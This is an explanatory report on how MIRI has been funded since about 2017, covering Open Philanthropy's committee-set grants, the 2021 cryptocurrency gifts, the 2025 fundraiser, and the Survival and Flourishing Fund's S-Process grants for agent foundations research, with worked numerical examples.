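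Habryka put more weight on MIRI's character. Its core staff had worked on AI safety when doing so brought little money or status, which he took as a strong sign of integrity. He thought that if they did something strange that he could not understand, they would often turn out to be right. He did not discuss the secrecy, but his argument applies to it well, because a donor who trusts people to act against their own interests can also believe them when they say that publishing would be harmful. He also cited MIRI's influence on the community, the strength of its staff, and the support of other funders he trusted.

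Integrity is a good reason to believe MIRI was not deceiving its donors, but a weaker reason to believe the research was working, because honest people can be wrong about their own progress.

The grant was small because MIRI already had enough money, and Habryka was unsure how much good another dollar would do there. In the same round the fund gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, partly because the center might otherwise have had to lay off many of its staff, although Habryka had serious doubts about its future. The relative sizes of the two grants therefore did not match his opinion of the two charities.

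Even donors who were right to trust MIRI lost something, because without results they could not easily change their minds. Suppose, as before, that MIRI's research has a 5% chance of succeeding, that each yearly gift to it then does 20 units of good, and that the same gift to an ordinary project would do 0.5. A donor who pays MIRI for two years without seeing anything expects

2 × (0.05 × 20) = 2.0 units.

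Now suppose the first year's publications would show whether the research was working. The donor could move the second gift elsewhere if it was not, and would expect

0.05 × 20 + (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 2.475 units.

Secrecy would have to make the research about 24% more productive to make up the difference. Soares expected a significant speed-up. The loss was also probably smaller in practice, because specialists had struggled to judge MIRI's work even when they could read it, and a single year of papers would rarely have shown them how good it was.

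Habryka's reliance on other funders' judgment was more doubtful. If each funder is reassured by the others, several grants may rest on one real investigation. Open Philanthropy was the largest of the funders he named. By September 2019 it was warning that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated such organisations more deeply than it had.

### How a committee set the 2019 grant

The warning appeared in Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, which described a new way for the funder to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. A single programme officer would normally have recommended each sum. Open Philanthropy had found it hard to settle on the right amounts and to know each organisation well enough to hold it to account for so much money.

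The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read material the organisations submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to set the size of each grant.

Open Philanthropy chose to average the members' proposed amounts, rather than require a majority vote or a consensus, so that individual judgement would still count. If three members would give a charity $500,000, $1 million and $6 million, the average is $2.5 million, even though two of them would give no more than $1 million. This suits a funder that accepts many failures for an occasional great success. It also makes a grant harder to interpret, because the amount can rise when one member becomes more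 enthusiastic or when another charity on the list needs less.

MIRI received its first grant under this system in February 2019, on top of the money still due from 2017. Open Philanthropy added to the grant that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. MIRI later reported the second half of the grant as about $1.06 million. If MIRI meant half of the original award, that award was about $2.1 million and the addition about $500,000. The grant was for general support, and MIRI planned to spend it on research, workshops, internships and its summer fellows programme.

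Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in earlier write-ups. In 2016 it had explained them in a long document and nine published reviews. It used the same sentence for $7.5 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that does no research on AI agents, so the sentence is poor evidence that anyone had looked at agent foundations again. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it expected to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years, but its pages on the 2019 and 2020 grants contain no such assessment.

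The committee could have done what Larks suggested and read MIRI's private work on behalf of other donors. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the material it received included any of that work.

### The $7.7 million grant of 2020

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, again for general support. The committee set the amount, and Open Philanthropy repeated its earlier sentence about the pros and cons. MIRI (2020) announced the grant in April as its largest to date. It remained the largest until a cryptocurrency gift in May 2021.

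Including what remained of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy would now provide $4.38 million a year, three and a half times the yearly amount it had agreed in 2017. MIRI expected this to cover about 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021, and it did cover about that share of the $14.5 million MIRI spent over the two years. Open Philanthropy had previously aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Larks had criticised that aim, arguing that it left good projects short of money or made charities and small donors do extra work to fill the gap.

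At first, $1.46 million of the grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had joined with Open Philanthropy to fund work on the long-term future. The rest matches the $6,243,750 in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2020). Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership with Delo. In an update to its *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said that other funders, whom it did not name, had provided the money instead and that the size of the grant had not changed.

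MIRI announced two smaller grants at the same time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. MIRI said the new grants had put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

Small donors' doubts about secrecy had little effect on MIRI's budget. The 2019 campaign fell short by about $400,000, but four months later MIRI announced a grant nineteen times that size. Open Philanthropy had never said that it found the research convincing, published or unpublished. It had decided in 2017 that the research had enough chance of being very valuable to justify funding it, and a funder who reasons this way can keep giving for some time without seeing new results.

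### No further general grant

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made another general grant to MIRI after 2020. As of July 2025, its page on the 2019 grant linked to the 2020 grant but to nothing later. Open Philanthropy's four general grants and a $150,000 grant for a retraining programme add up to $14.76 million, which is consistent with the EA Forum's figure of over $14.7 million as of July 2022. The higher total of $15.9 million in MIRI's own list can include matching money, so it does not necessarily mean there was another grant.

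The two-year term ended in early 2022. By then MIRI had concluded that its newer research had largely failed, and cryptocurrency donors had given it almost $20 million in one month of 2021. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy closed the committee and handed its work to two new teams. Any of these might have made renewal less likely, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained publicly why it stopped.

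## The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 and the return to fundraising in 2025

In May 2021 two cryptocurrency holders gave MIRI almost $20 million, about a third more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it combined. An anonymous investor made the larger gift, 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Holders of MKR tokens vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital currency meant to keep a steady value. The other donor, Vitalik Buterin, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $4,378,159.

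MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, according to ProPublica. It had received $24.8 million in the ten years from 2010 to 2019.

It is unclear which of MIRI's earlier Ethereum donors made this gift. In its 2021 announcement, MIRI said it was the investor who had given in May 2017, but its donor page credits the investor who gave in 2018. The page already had this wording in November 2024. The two earlier gifts were worth $1.01 million and $1.02 million, so somebody may have mixed them up. The announcement is closer to the event, but the donor page explicitly distinguishes the two investors. Whichever investor it was, the 2021 gift was roughly fifteen times as large as their earlier one.

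MIRI published no explanation from either donor. The only condition it reported was a limit on how quickly it could spend the anonymous gift.

### A failed project and no replacement

Five months earlier, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) had announced the failure of the research its leaders had been most excited about. That research, a mostly private project begun in 2017, aimed to find a basis for building AI other than gradient descent. Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also lost hope because progress was slow compared with how soon they expected human-level AI.

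MIRI had nothing ready to replace the failed project. It might combine several approaches, commit to a new one after some exploration, or reuse parts of the old one. It could not simply adopt a popular approach from elsewhere, because its leaders were pessimistic about most of those too. Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments.

Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations. Other MIRI researchers had continued that work alongside the 2017 project, though it had not been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI picked out two pieces of this mathematics as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel,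 is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

MIRI did not hold a fundraiser that winter. It had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from others, and it wanted its plans to be "more solid" before making its case to donors. The two donors of May 2021 gave before those plans were firm.

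MIRI's spending fell after the gifts, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $6.8 million in 2021 and about $5.4 million in 2022. Its net assets rose from $9.6 million at the end of 2020 to $29.6 million at the end of 2021, enough to cover more than five years of spending at the 2022 rate.

The team shrank less than the fall in spending suggests. Wages fell from $4.1 million to $3.5 million, only about a quarter of the total drop. MIRI had also spent more than it expected in 2020 on moving staff out of Berkeley and on COVID-19 precautions. But some highly paid staff did leave. Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer MIRI had recruited in 2018, was its highest-paid employee in 2021, at $599,902, but was not among its best-paid staff in 2022.

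In 2016 MIRI had hired cautiously because it was unsure it could keep paying salaries. By 2021 it could afford a much larger team, but its leaders had no main project they believed in for that team to work on.

### What the spending schedule did

MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the anonymous gift each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6 million would become available in 2025.

A schedule like this can help a group that is still looking for a plan. With a large sum and no restrictions, the group might hire people for a project it only half believes in, and have little left when it thinks of a better one. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance each year of finding a plan worth pursuing. If the money lasts one year, the chance of finding a plan in time is 25%. If the money lasts four years, the chance is

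1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

In the other 32% of cases, the donor has paid for four years of searching and the group has found nothing.

The anonymous donor's instalments also depended only on the date. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had said in 2016 that it would reassess MIRI after two years and had listed what might persuade it to continue. Under the donor's schedule, MIRI could change direction without asking permission, but it also had no reason to explain its new direction to the donor.

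The limit probably made little difference to what MIRI spent. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024), it had $12.2 million free of donor restrictions at the end of 2022 and $10.7 million a year later. It had $9.0 million at the end of 2024, according to its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025). MIRI could have spent millions more in each of those years without touching the restricted money, but chose not to.

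MIRI's accounts show a locked balance of $6,085,297 at the end of 2024, about $492,000 more than MIRI had said would become available in 2025. The difference probably arose because the tokens lost about 3% of their value before MIRI could sell them. MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its value when received, and its 2021 tax return shows a loss of $495,133 on assets it sold.

Although money was not what held the research back, the two gifts still meant that MIRI did not have to raise money for several years. At the end of 2023, its net assets were $19.7 million, slightly less than the gifts had been worth. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, MIRI would have used up its reserves by about then. It would have had to make much deeper cuts or go back to donors while it was still deciding what to do.

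### From research to public warnings

In 2023, MIRI turned to a new plan of communications and research on AI governance. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" MIRI's new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to make advanced AI safe in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the development of the most advanced systems for a very long time.

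MIRI's audited spending shows the change. The 2025 figures come from its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Management and fundraising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.58 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 5.36 |
| 2023 | 5.10 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 7.08 |
| 2024 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 6.48 |
| 2025 | 1.76 | 3.80 | 2.09 | 7.66 |

Research fell from about two-thirds of spending in 2022 to less than a quarter in 2025. Even these figures overstate MIRI's spending on mathematics, because most of its governance work is counted as research. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its tax return for 2024, lists three publications under research, all about governance. Two dealt with testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third with checking whether countries were keeping to an agreement on AI. Salaries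 for research staff fell from $3.3 million in 2023 to $1.3 million in 2025.

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that argues for stopping the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising that year, up from $250 the year before.

The last $6.1 million of the anonymous gift became available in the same year. This was about four-fifths of what MIRI spent in 2025, when outreach cost more than twice as much as research. The donor had given the money when MIRI was still mainly a research organisation, but did not restrict its purpose, so MIRI was free to spend it on outreach. Nothing shows whether the donor approved.

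### When to ask again

MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser at the end of 2024, its first since 2019, but called it off because it still had just over two years of reserves, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. It had spent less than planned, and its investments, mostly in shares and bonds, had done well. They earned $1.4 million in 2024, while gifts and grants brought in $0.6 million. The investments lost $2.1 million in 2022 but gained about $2.6 million overall in the four years to 2025.

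MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded its technical research would also pay for communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler. Donors needed to believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, that nobody was ready to build it safely, and that MIRI could help explain this to governments and the public, but they no longer needed an opinion on logical uncertainty.

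One reader complained that the update included almost nothing about what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that much of the effort had gone into hiring and long projects, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

### The 2025 campaign

MIRI made that appeal in December 2025. Its target was $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. A stretch target of $10 million would allow it to hire faster and try more experiments.

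MIRI told donors that it wanted to expand its communications team of about seven people. One new employee might follow developments in AI and coordinate a response, and another might measure which arguments worked. The governance team would turn its draft of an international agreement into detailed proposals that politicians could use. MIRI cited the book as evidence that it could reach people. The book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and some members of Congress had said it influenced their thinking. But MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book brought in.

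Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the whole match and bring the total to about $3.4 million. The total was 57% of the target, but donors' own gifts were only 41% of the $4.4 million that MIRI had hoped to get from them. Most of the donations came after Christmas Eve, by which time donors had given $514,853. They gave $582,427 on 31 December alone.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true if the matching money counts. Without the matches, donors gave about $1.8 million in 2025, compared with about $2.2 million in 2017, and the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation. The number of donors was almost the same, 358 in 2017 and about 350 in 2025.

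The new strategy looks better in this comparison without cryptocurrency, which supplied about $1.65 million of the 2017 total during that year's price boom. In 2025 prices were falling, and MIRI's accounts record only $118,510 in donated cryptocurrency for the whole year. On these figures, the campaign raised at least $1.68 million in other forms even before the match, about twice as much as in December 2017. Some donors may have sold coins and given the proceeds, which the accounts would not show. Still, MIRI seems to have had considerably more support in 2025 from people who had not recently made a fortune.

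About 155 of the donors had given before, and the other 195 were new. The returning donors provided 62% of the money. If that percentage leaves out the match, they gave about $1.1 million, nearly twice what the whole 2019 campaign had raised.

The appeal hardly mentioned agent foundations, so none of these donors was judging it by giving. Some returning donors may have preferred MIRI's old research and kept giving because they trusted the people there, while others may have given more because MIRI had moved away from that research.

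### The gifts of early 2026

The campaign left MIRI about $2.6 million short of its target, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target. MIRI now lists among its largest donors a new anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2026 and is probably the same person.

Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Only the anonymous gift of 2021 was larger. Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had granted $7.7 million in 2020.

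MIRI thanked Moskovitz but gave no reason for the gift, and he does not appear to have published one. Open Philanthropy's old assessments do not establish his reasons, because its staff and advisers wrote them and they dealt mostly with mathematical research that was no longer MIRI's main work.

MIRI had expected to start 2026 with $10 million if the campaign raised nothing. The campaign and the two later gifts added $16.3 million. That would bring the total to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at the $8 million MIRI planned to spend in 2026. MIRI said it could now be much more confident about hiring and carrying out ambitious plans.

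### Technical research in the 2026 budget

MIRI drew up its 2026 budget before these gifts arrived. It expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research figure included most of its governance work. MIRI said it continued to support "a small amount" of technical research on making AI safe, but gave no figure. Research as a whole was about 28% of the budget, so the share for technical work must have been much lower.

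MIRI also did not say that it would use the new money to rebuild its technical research. In 2021 its leaders had no research plan they believed in. By 2026 they believed in their plan, but it required writers, policy specialists and people who could speak to politicians, and few mathematicians.

A small exception was the $192,911 MIRI held at the end of 2025 that donors had restricted to an "Eisenstat Research Program", presumably named after Sam Eisenstat, one of the mathematicians who joined its research staff in 2017. MIRI could spend this money only on that programme, whereas the general support that had paid for most of its earlier mathematics had left it free to stop doing that work.

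## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for MIRI and for independent researchers

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's programme and named MIRI as one of two charities to receive it. The money MIRI was holding for the programme probably came through SFF. That year SFF recommended slightly more for independent work on agent foundations than for MIRI's general budget.

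The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and then donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, decide which to fund. According to SFF, it started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Tallinn's donations had funded. Andrew Critch, whom MIRI had hired as a researcher in 2015, co-founded BERI and then set up SFF with Tallinn's support.

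BERI also gave directly to MIRI, which credits it with $1.1 million in total, including the $300,000 grant of 2020. Adding the $3.4 million that MIRI lists under SFF and the $1.6 million under Tallinn's own name gives $6.1 million, more than MIRI credits to Vitalik Buterin. Tallinn's true total is somewhat lower, because other donors supplied part of SFF's money, and is well below the $15.6 million that one anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave in 2021.

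### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF uses a method called the S-Process, where the S stands for "simulation". Critch, Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two others developed it, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. In each round, the funders choose four to twelve recommenders to read the applications.

For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how much money the applicant could take before another dollar did no good. Each dollar up to that point is worth less than the one before. Recommenders read each other's notes, argue, and revise their estimates. The funder rates the recommenders the same way, deciding how much the first dollar given on each person's advice is worth and how quickly that value falls.

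A computer program then allocates the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whose advice the funder values most at that point, then to the applicant that recommender values most. The funder can adjust the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Ana and Ben each rate a theory group and a policy group as follows, with values that decline linearly.

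| | Theory group | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 for the first dollar, 0 at $200,000 | 6 for the first dollar, 0 at $400,000 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 for the first dollar, 0 at $400,000 |

Each of them directs $50,000. If Ana gives all of hers to the theory group, she values the last dollar at

10 × (1 − 50,000/200,000) = 7.5.

She never values a dollar to the policy group at more than 6, so the theory group gets her whole $50,000. Ben gives his to the policy group. The theory group therefore gets half the money, even though Ben thinks it is worthless.

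The result would be different if the funder averaged their ratings first. The theory group's first dollar would be worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The policy group's first dollar would be worth 8, and its hundred-thousandth would still be worth

8 × (1 − 100,000/400,000) = 6.

The policy group would get everything. Ana can get the theory group funded because she controls a share of the money, and the size of that share depends on how much the funder trusts her. If the funder had let her direct only $10,000, the theory group would have received $10,000.

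The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) that it had designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender was excited to fund, and that the results did not represent the recommenders' average opinion. At that time, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the funder could still make the grant.

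By 2024 SFF had added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's ratings and directs its own share of the funding. SFF also put asterisks on any grant that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. Recommenders disowned one grant in 2024 and two in 2025, none of them for MIRI or agent foundations.

### Grants to MIRI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these grants for MIRI's own use:

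| Round | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $340,000 | Tallinn $280,000, Jed McCaleb $40,000, SFF's own account $20,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | Tallinn |
| 2021 to 2023 | None listed | |
| 2024 | $54,000 | Tallinn |
| 2025 | Up to $1,607,000, as a match | Tallinn |
| 2026 | None listed | |

The total is $2.5 million, less than the $3.4 million on MIRI's donor page, probably because MIRI also counts money for projects it hosts.

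MIRI received the second-largest sum in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2020 rounds, when it was still keeping most of its newer research private. Two of the six recommenders in the second round let SFF publish their names, according to SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). One was Habryka, who had argued at the Long-Term Future Fund the year before that MIRI should be trusted. SFF did not publish which recommenders had supported MIRI or what any of them thought of its research.

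The gap in SFF's grants to MIRI from 2021 to 2023 is weak evidence of what SFF thought of MIRI. MIRI had just received almost $20 million in cryptocurrency and was not raising money, so it may not have applied. SFF lists only the grants it recommends, so readers can't tell whether it turned MIRI down.

SFF published more detail for the next two rounds. It divided its recommenders into a six-person Main Track and two three-person panels, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, for applications related to those themes. Recommenders could also fund applicants outside their theme, and often did. MIRI's $54,000 in 2024 came entirely from the Freedom Track, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That amount was less than 1% of MIRI's spending that year.

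In 2025 the award was thirty times as large. The Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 of it and the Main Track $46,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The simulated average recommender gave MIRI nothing. As in the example, one or more enthusiasts seem to have gotten the applicant funded. But the simulated allocation might also have been zero because MIRI was already due to receive so much.

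The Freedom Track also directed far more money in 2025, $14.0 million compared with $3.3 million in 2024. SFF had expected $4 million at most. The track's members were Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and a third, anonymous person. Mowshowitz had recommended on his blog in the winter of 2017 that people donate to MIRI, but nothing published shows which of the three backed MIRI in 2025.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares were two of the six Main Track recommenders that year. SFF recommenders who have a conflict of interest with an organisation may answer questions about it, but they cannot fund it and they stay out of the rest of the discussion. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from a panel on which neither man sat, which is consistent with this rule.

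MIRI also improved its chances by taking the whole award as a matching grant. SFF introduced matching grants in 2025 and gave applicants who chose them a better rating, because their grants would also bring in outside money. Applicants chose their own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar that others gave, and MIRI chose $1. To claim the full award, it would have needed about $400,000 from other donors at the top rate and $6.4 million at the bottom rate. Donors gave $1.8 million, so MIRI could not have claimed the full amount at a much lower rate.

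By then MIRI was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on research. SFF's largest award to MIRI is therefore not evidence of support for agent foundations, which SFF was funding separately.

### Researchers with their own grants

SFF had already supported some related research outside MIRI. In the first half of 2021 it recommended that Tallinn give $898,000 for Critch's work at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch's interests include logical uncertainty, the subject of logical induction, but also problems far from agent foundations. From 2023 SFF funded individuals and small groups whose work was more clearly in that field. The sums in this table are in thousands of dollars.

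| Recipient | Research | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | How to state a goal in mathematics so that a powerful AI could safely pursue it | 55 | | | |
| Eisenstat Research Program | How a mind can organise what it knows into concepts | | 103 | 593 | 500 |
| John Wentworth | Which concepts different minds will have in common | | | 258 | |
| David Lorell | The same question, with Wentworth | | | 230 | |
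| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents that learn, including infra-Bayesianism | | | 140 | |
| James Payor | How programs can reason about and trust one another | | | 202 | 207 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | Technical research in agent foundations and, in 2025, algorithm design | | | 244 | 203 |
| Dovetail | Whether a system that reliably achieves goals must be built like an agent | | | | 1,019 |

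Wentworth's question matters for safety because people may want to give an AI a goal that involves things like trees or human beings. If any mind that studies a forest ends up with roughly the concept of a tree, people have a better chance of finding that concept inside the AI and referring to it. If minds can divide up the world in completely different ways, the AI may have no concept that matches what people mean.

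Dovetail's question arises because a system's behaviour alone does not show how it works. A table listing the right response to every situation would behave like an agent without having beliefs or making plans. Such a table would be too large for any real computer, so the harder question is whether a system small enough to build could behave that well without something like beliefs and plans inside it.

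Several of these people, including Eisenstat and Kosoy, had worked on the same subjects for MIRI, so their funding had changed more than their research. MIRI's leaders decided how to spend its general support, but only Wentworth can decide how to use an SFF grant for "research led by John Wentworth".

Most of these recipients are not charities, so they need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the grant. MIRI sponsors Eisenstat's programme, a role it shared with a charity called Ashgro until 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, received the grants for Wentworth and Lorell.

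The grants were large enough to support serious work. Wentworth's $258,000 is near the bottom of the $250,000 to $375,000 that another full-time researcher would have cost MIRI in 2016, though prices have risen since. But a single researcher has no large reserve. SFF recommended $628,000 for Wentworth, Lorell and CORAL together in 2025, and lists nothing for them in 2026. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere. If they did apply, they had to replace the money within a year, whereas MIRI could go several years without a successful fundraiser.

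SFF reduces this problem with speculation grants, which it pays before a round ends. Wentworth got $200,000 of his $258,000 this way, and Lorell $130,000 of his $230,000. Payor's speculation grant was $210,000, slightly more than the $202,000 the recommenders later recommended. SFF's rules entitled him to the larger sum, so their recommendation did not change what he received that year.

### How much of SFF's money went to agent foundations

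SFF does not sort its grants by field, so any total for agent foundations depends on which grants one counts. The totals below include grants to recipients that work mainly on the mathematics of how agents reason, choose, form concepts or trust each other, or that exist to support people who do. They exclude general support for MIRI and grants to groups for which such theory is only part of a wider programme.

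| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations grants | $1.67 million | $1.93 million |
| SFF's main round | $34.3 million | $63.6 million |
| Share | 4.9% | 3.0% |

About $29 million of the 2025 round went to AI work of all kinds. Agent foundations received $1.67 million, less than 6% of that, but this was about as much as MIRI spent in total in 2015, including on offices and administrative staff. In 2026 agent foundations received about 16% more, but the round as a whole nearly doubled.

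Timaeus, the Topos Institute, ACS Research and the fellowship organiser PIBBSS also support some theory that overlaps with agent foundations. Counting everything SFF recommended for these four groups would raise the 2025 total sharply, to about $3.9 million, or 11% of the round. That would overstate the funding for agent foundations, because most of their work is on other subjects.

Counting Payor's 2026 grant under this rule is also debatable, because SFF says the grant is for "Formal Verification Foundations Research" and MIRI's 2014 agenda left out program verification. Without this grant, the 2026 total would be $1.72 million.

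The track figures for 2025 give some idea of how widely recommenders shared the interest in agent foundations. The seven grants that year received this much from each source:

| Source of the recommendation | Agent foundations | Share of that source's money |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $634,000 | 4.2% |
| Freedom Track | $691,000 | 4.9% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% |
| Simulated average recommender | $342,000 | 9.6% |

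The average recommender supported all seven and gave them about twice as large a share of its money as either of the bigger tracks did. If only one recommender had favored these grants, they would probably have done worse under averaging, so support for this research seems to have been fairly broad that year, at least outside the Fairness Track. The evidence is not conclusive, because two or three very high ratings can pull up an average of twelve ratings.

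Support also depended on who the recommenders were. In 2024 Eisenstat's programme got all of its $103,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track, whose members included the writer Scott Alexander and the AI forecaster Benjamin Todd. The following year a Main Track that included Soares and Bourgon recommended $251,000 for it. Soares had spent years on agent foundations and had hired some of these researchers, so he could judge the work much better than most people, but he was also more likely to think it important. MIRI was to receive part of Eisenstat's grant, so Soares and Bourgon may have had to stand aside for that decision. SFF has not said whether they did.

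If SFF had had a larger budget, the extra money would not necessarily have gone to this field. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates what the fund's recommenders would have done with more. With another $15 million, an increase of more than 40%, they would have added $40,000 for the charity that sponsors Payor, or about a fifth of Payor's grant. An applicant sponsored by MIRI, probably MIRI itself, would have received another $160,000. SFF left out small increases, so the calculation does not cover every recipient. The recommenders seem to have thought that Payor, at least, already had most of the funding that would be useful.

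### Moskovitz's money in 2026

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round, and paid for 93% of its agent foundations grants.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| AFFINE | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 |
| Total | $130,000 | $1,799,000 |

Tallinn had provided all $1.67 million the year before, so by these figures his support almost disappeared. He may not have thought any less of the research, because when a second funder is willing to cover most of a grant, the first can spend the money on something else. Payor's grant, for example, was nearly the same size in both years, $202,000 and then $207,000, but Tallinn's share fell from the whole amount to $9,000. In the second year, Tallinn put more than $2 million into one organisation, Oath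 Technologies.

Eisenstat's programme, AFFINE and Payor together received $1.04 million in 2025 and $910,000 in 2026. For these three, Moskovitz's money seems mainly to have replaced Tallinn's. The clear addition was the grant to Dovetail, which had received nothing from SFF before and got more than half of the year's total. Without that grant, SFF's support for agent foundations would have fallen by 45%.

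SFF has not published its reason for giving Dovetail $1 million. Moskovitz could have followed a recommender who admired Dovetail, or made the decision himself when he adjusted the final amounts. The round number might also have been the most Dovetail asked for.

Moskovitz was also the main source of money for Open Philanthropy, whose staff had doubted the value of agent foundations in 2016. A decade later, he funded the same kind of research through SFF on the advice of different people. These grants do not show that Open Philanthropy had changed its view, since SFF did not list it as the funder. Though smaller than his $10 million gift to MIRI earlier in 2026, they probably did more for agent foundations, because MIRI by then did little mathematics.

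### The case for and against the process

Mowshowitz has been an SFF recommender four times and described his latest round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). He thought SFF was unusually good at getting everyone to cooperate and at shutting out people who tried to game the system. He had also worried that having money to direct might damage his "epistemic environment", meaning his ability to get honest information from the people around him. People who hope for a grant have a reason to flatter the recommender and hide bad news. He wrote that this had not happened to him at SFF, so he was less worried but still planned to watch for it.

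He is well placed to describe the process but cannot fully settle his own question, because he might not have noticed if applicants had begun to tell him what he wanted to hear. Habryka, who helped design the S-Process, sees a similar danger in grantmaking generally. Lightcone Commons, a grants platform run by his organisation, warns on its website that applicants have a reason to oversell themselves and that few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad.

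The S-Process is more exposed to overselling than a majority vote would be, because an applicant needs to convince only one person. Suppose a weak applicant has a 5% chance of badly misleading any particular recommender. With twelve recommenders who judge independently, the chance of misleading at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The discussions between recommenders should lower this figure, since a sceptic can point out what an enthusiast has missed. The funder can also limit the damage by giving each recommender only part of the money. Open Philanthropy took a comparable risk in 2017, when it relied heavily on one very favourable review of logical induction.

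The S-Process is meant to give a chance to research like agent foundations, which most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers would probably have voted against in 2016. As a result, it also funds more projects that turn out to be worthless.

SFF's lack of published reasons is harder to defend. SFF publishes names and amounts but no assessment of the research. Recommenders may publish their own notes, provided they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous. The announcement shows which tracks supported giving Eisenstat's programme $593,000, but not why, or whether anyone on those tracks had read the mathematics. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, published its reasons for its first grant to MIRI.

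There is also much overlap among the people involved. Critch worked at MIRI before he founded SFF. Habryka helped design the S-Process, served as a recommender, and runs the charity that sponsored Wentworth and Lorell. Soares used to ask funders for money and later advised one. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and SFF's conflict-of-interest rule deals with the most obvious cases. But recommenders can still share the same assumptions, so when several of them support a project, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

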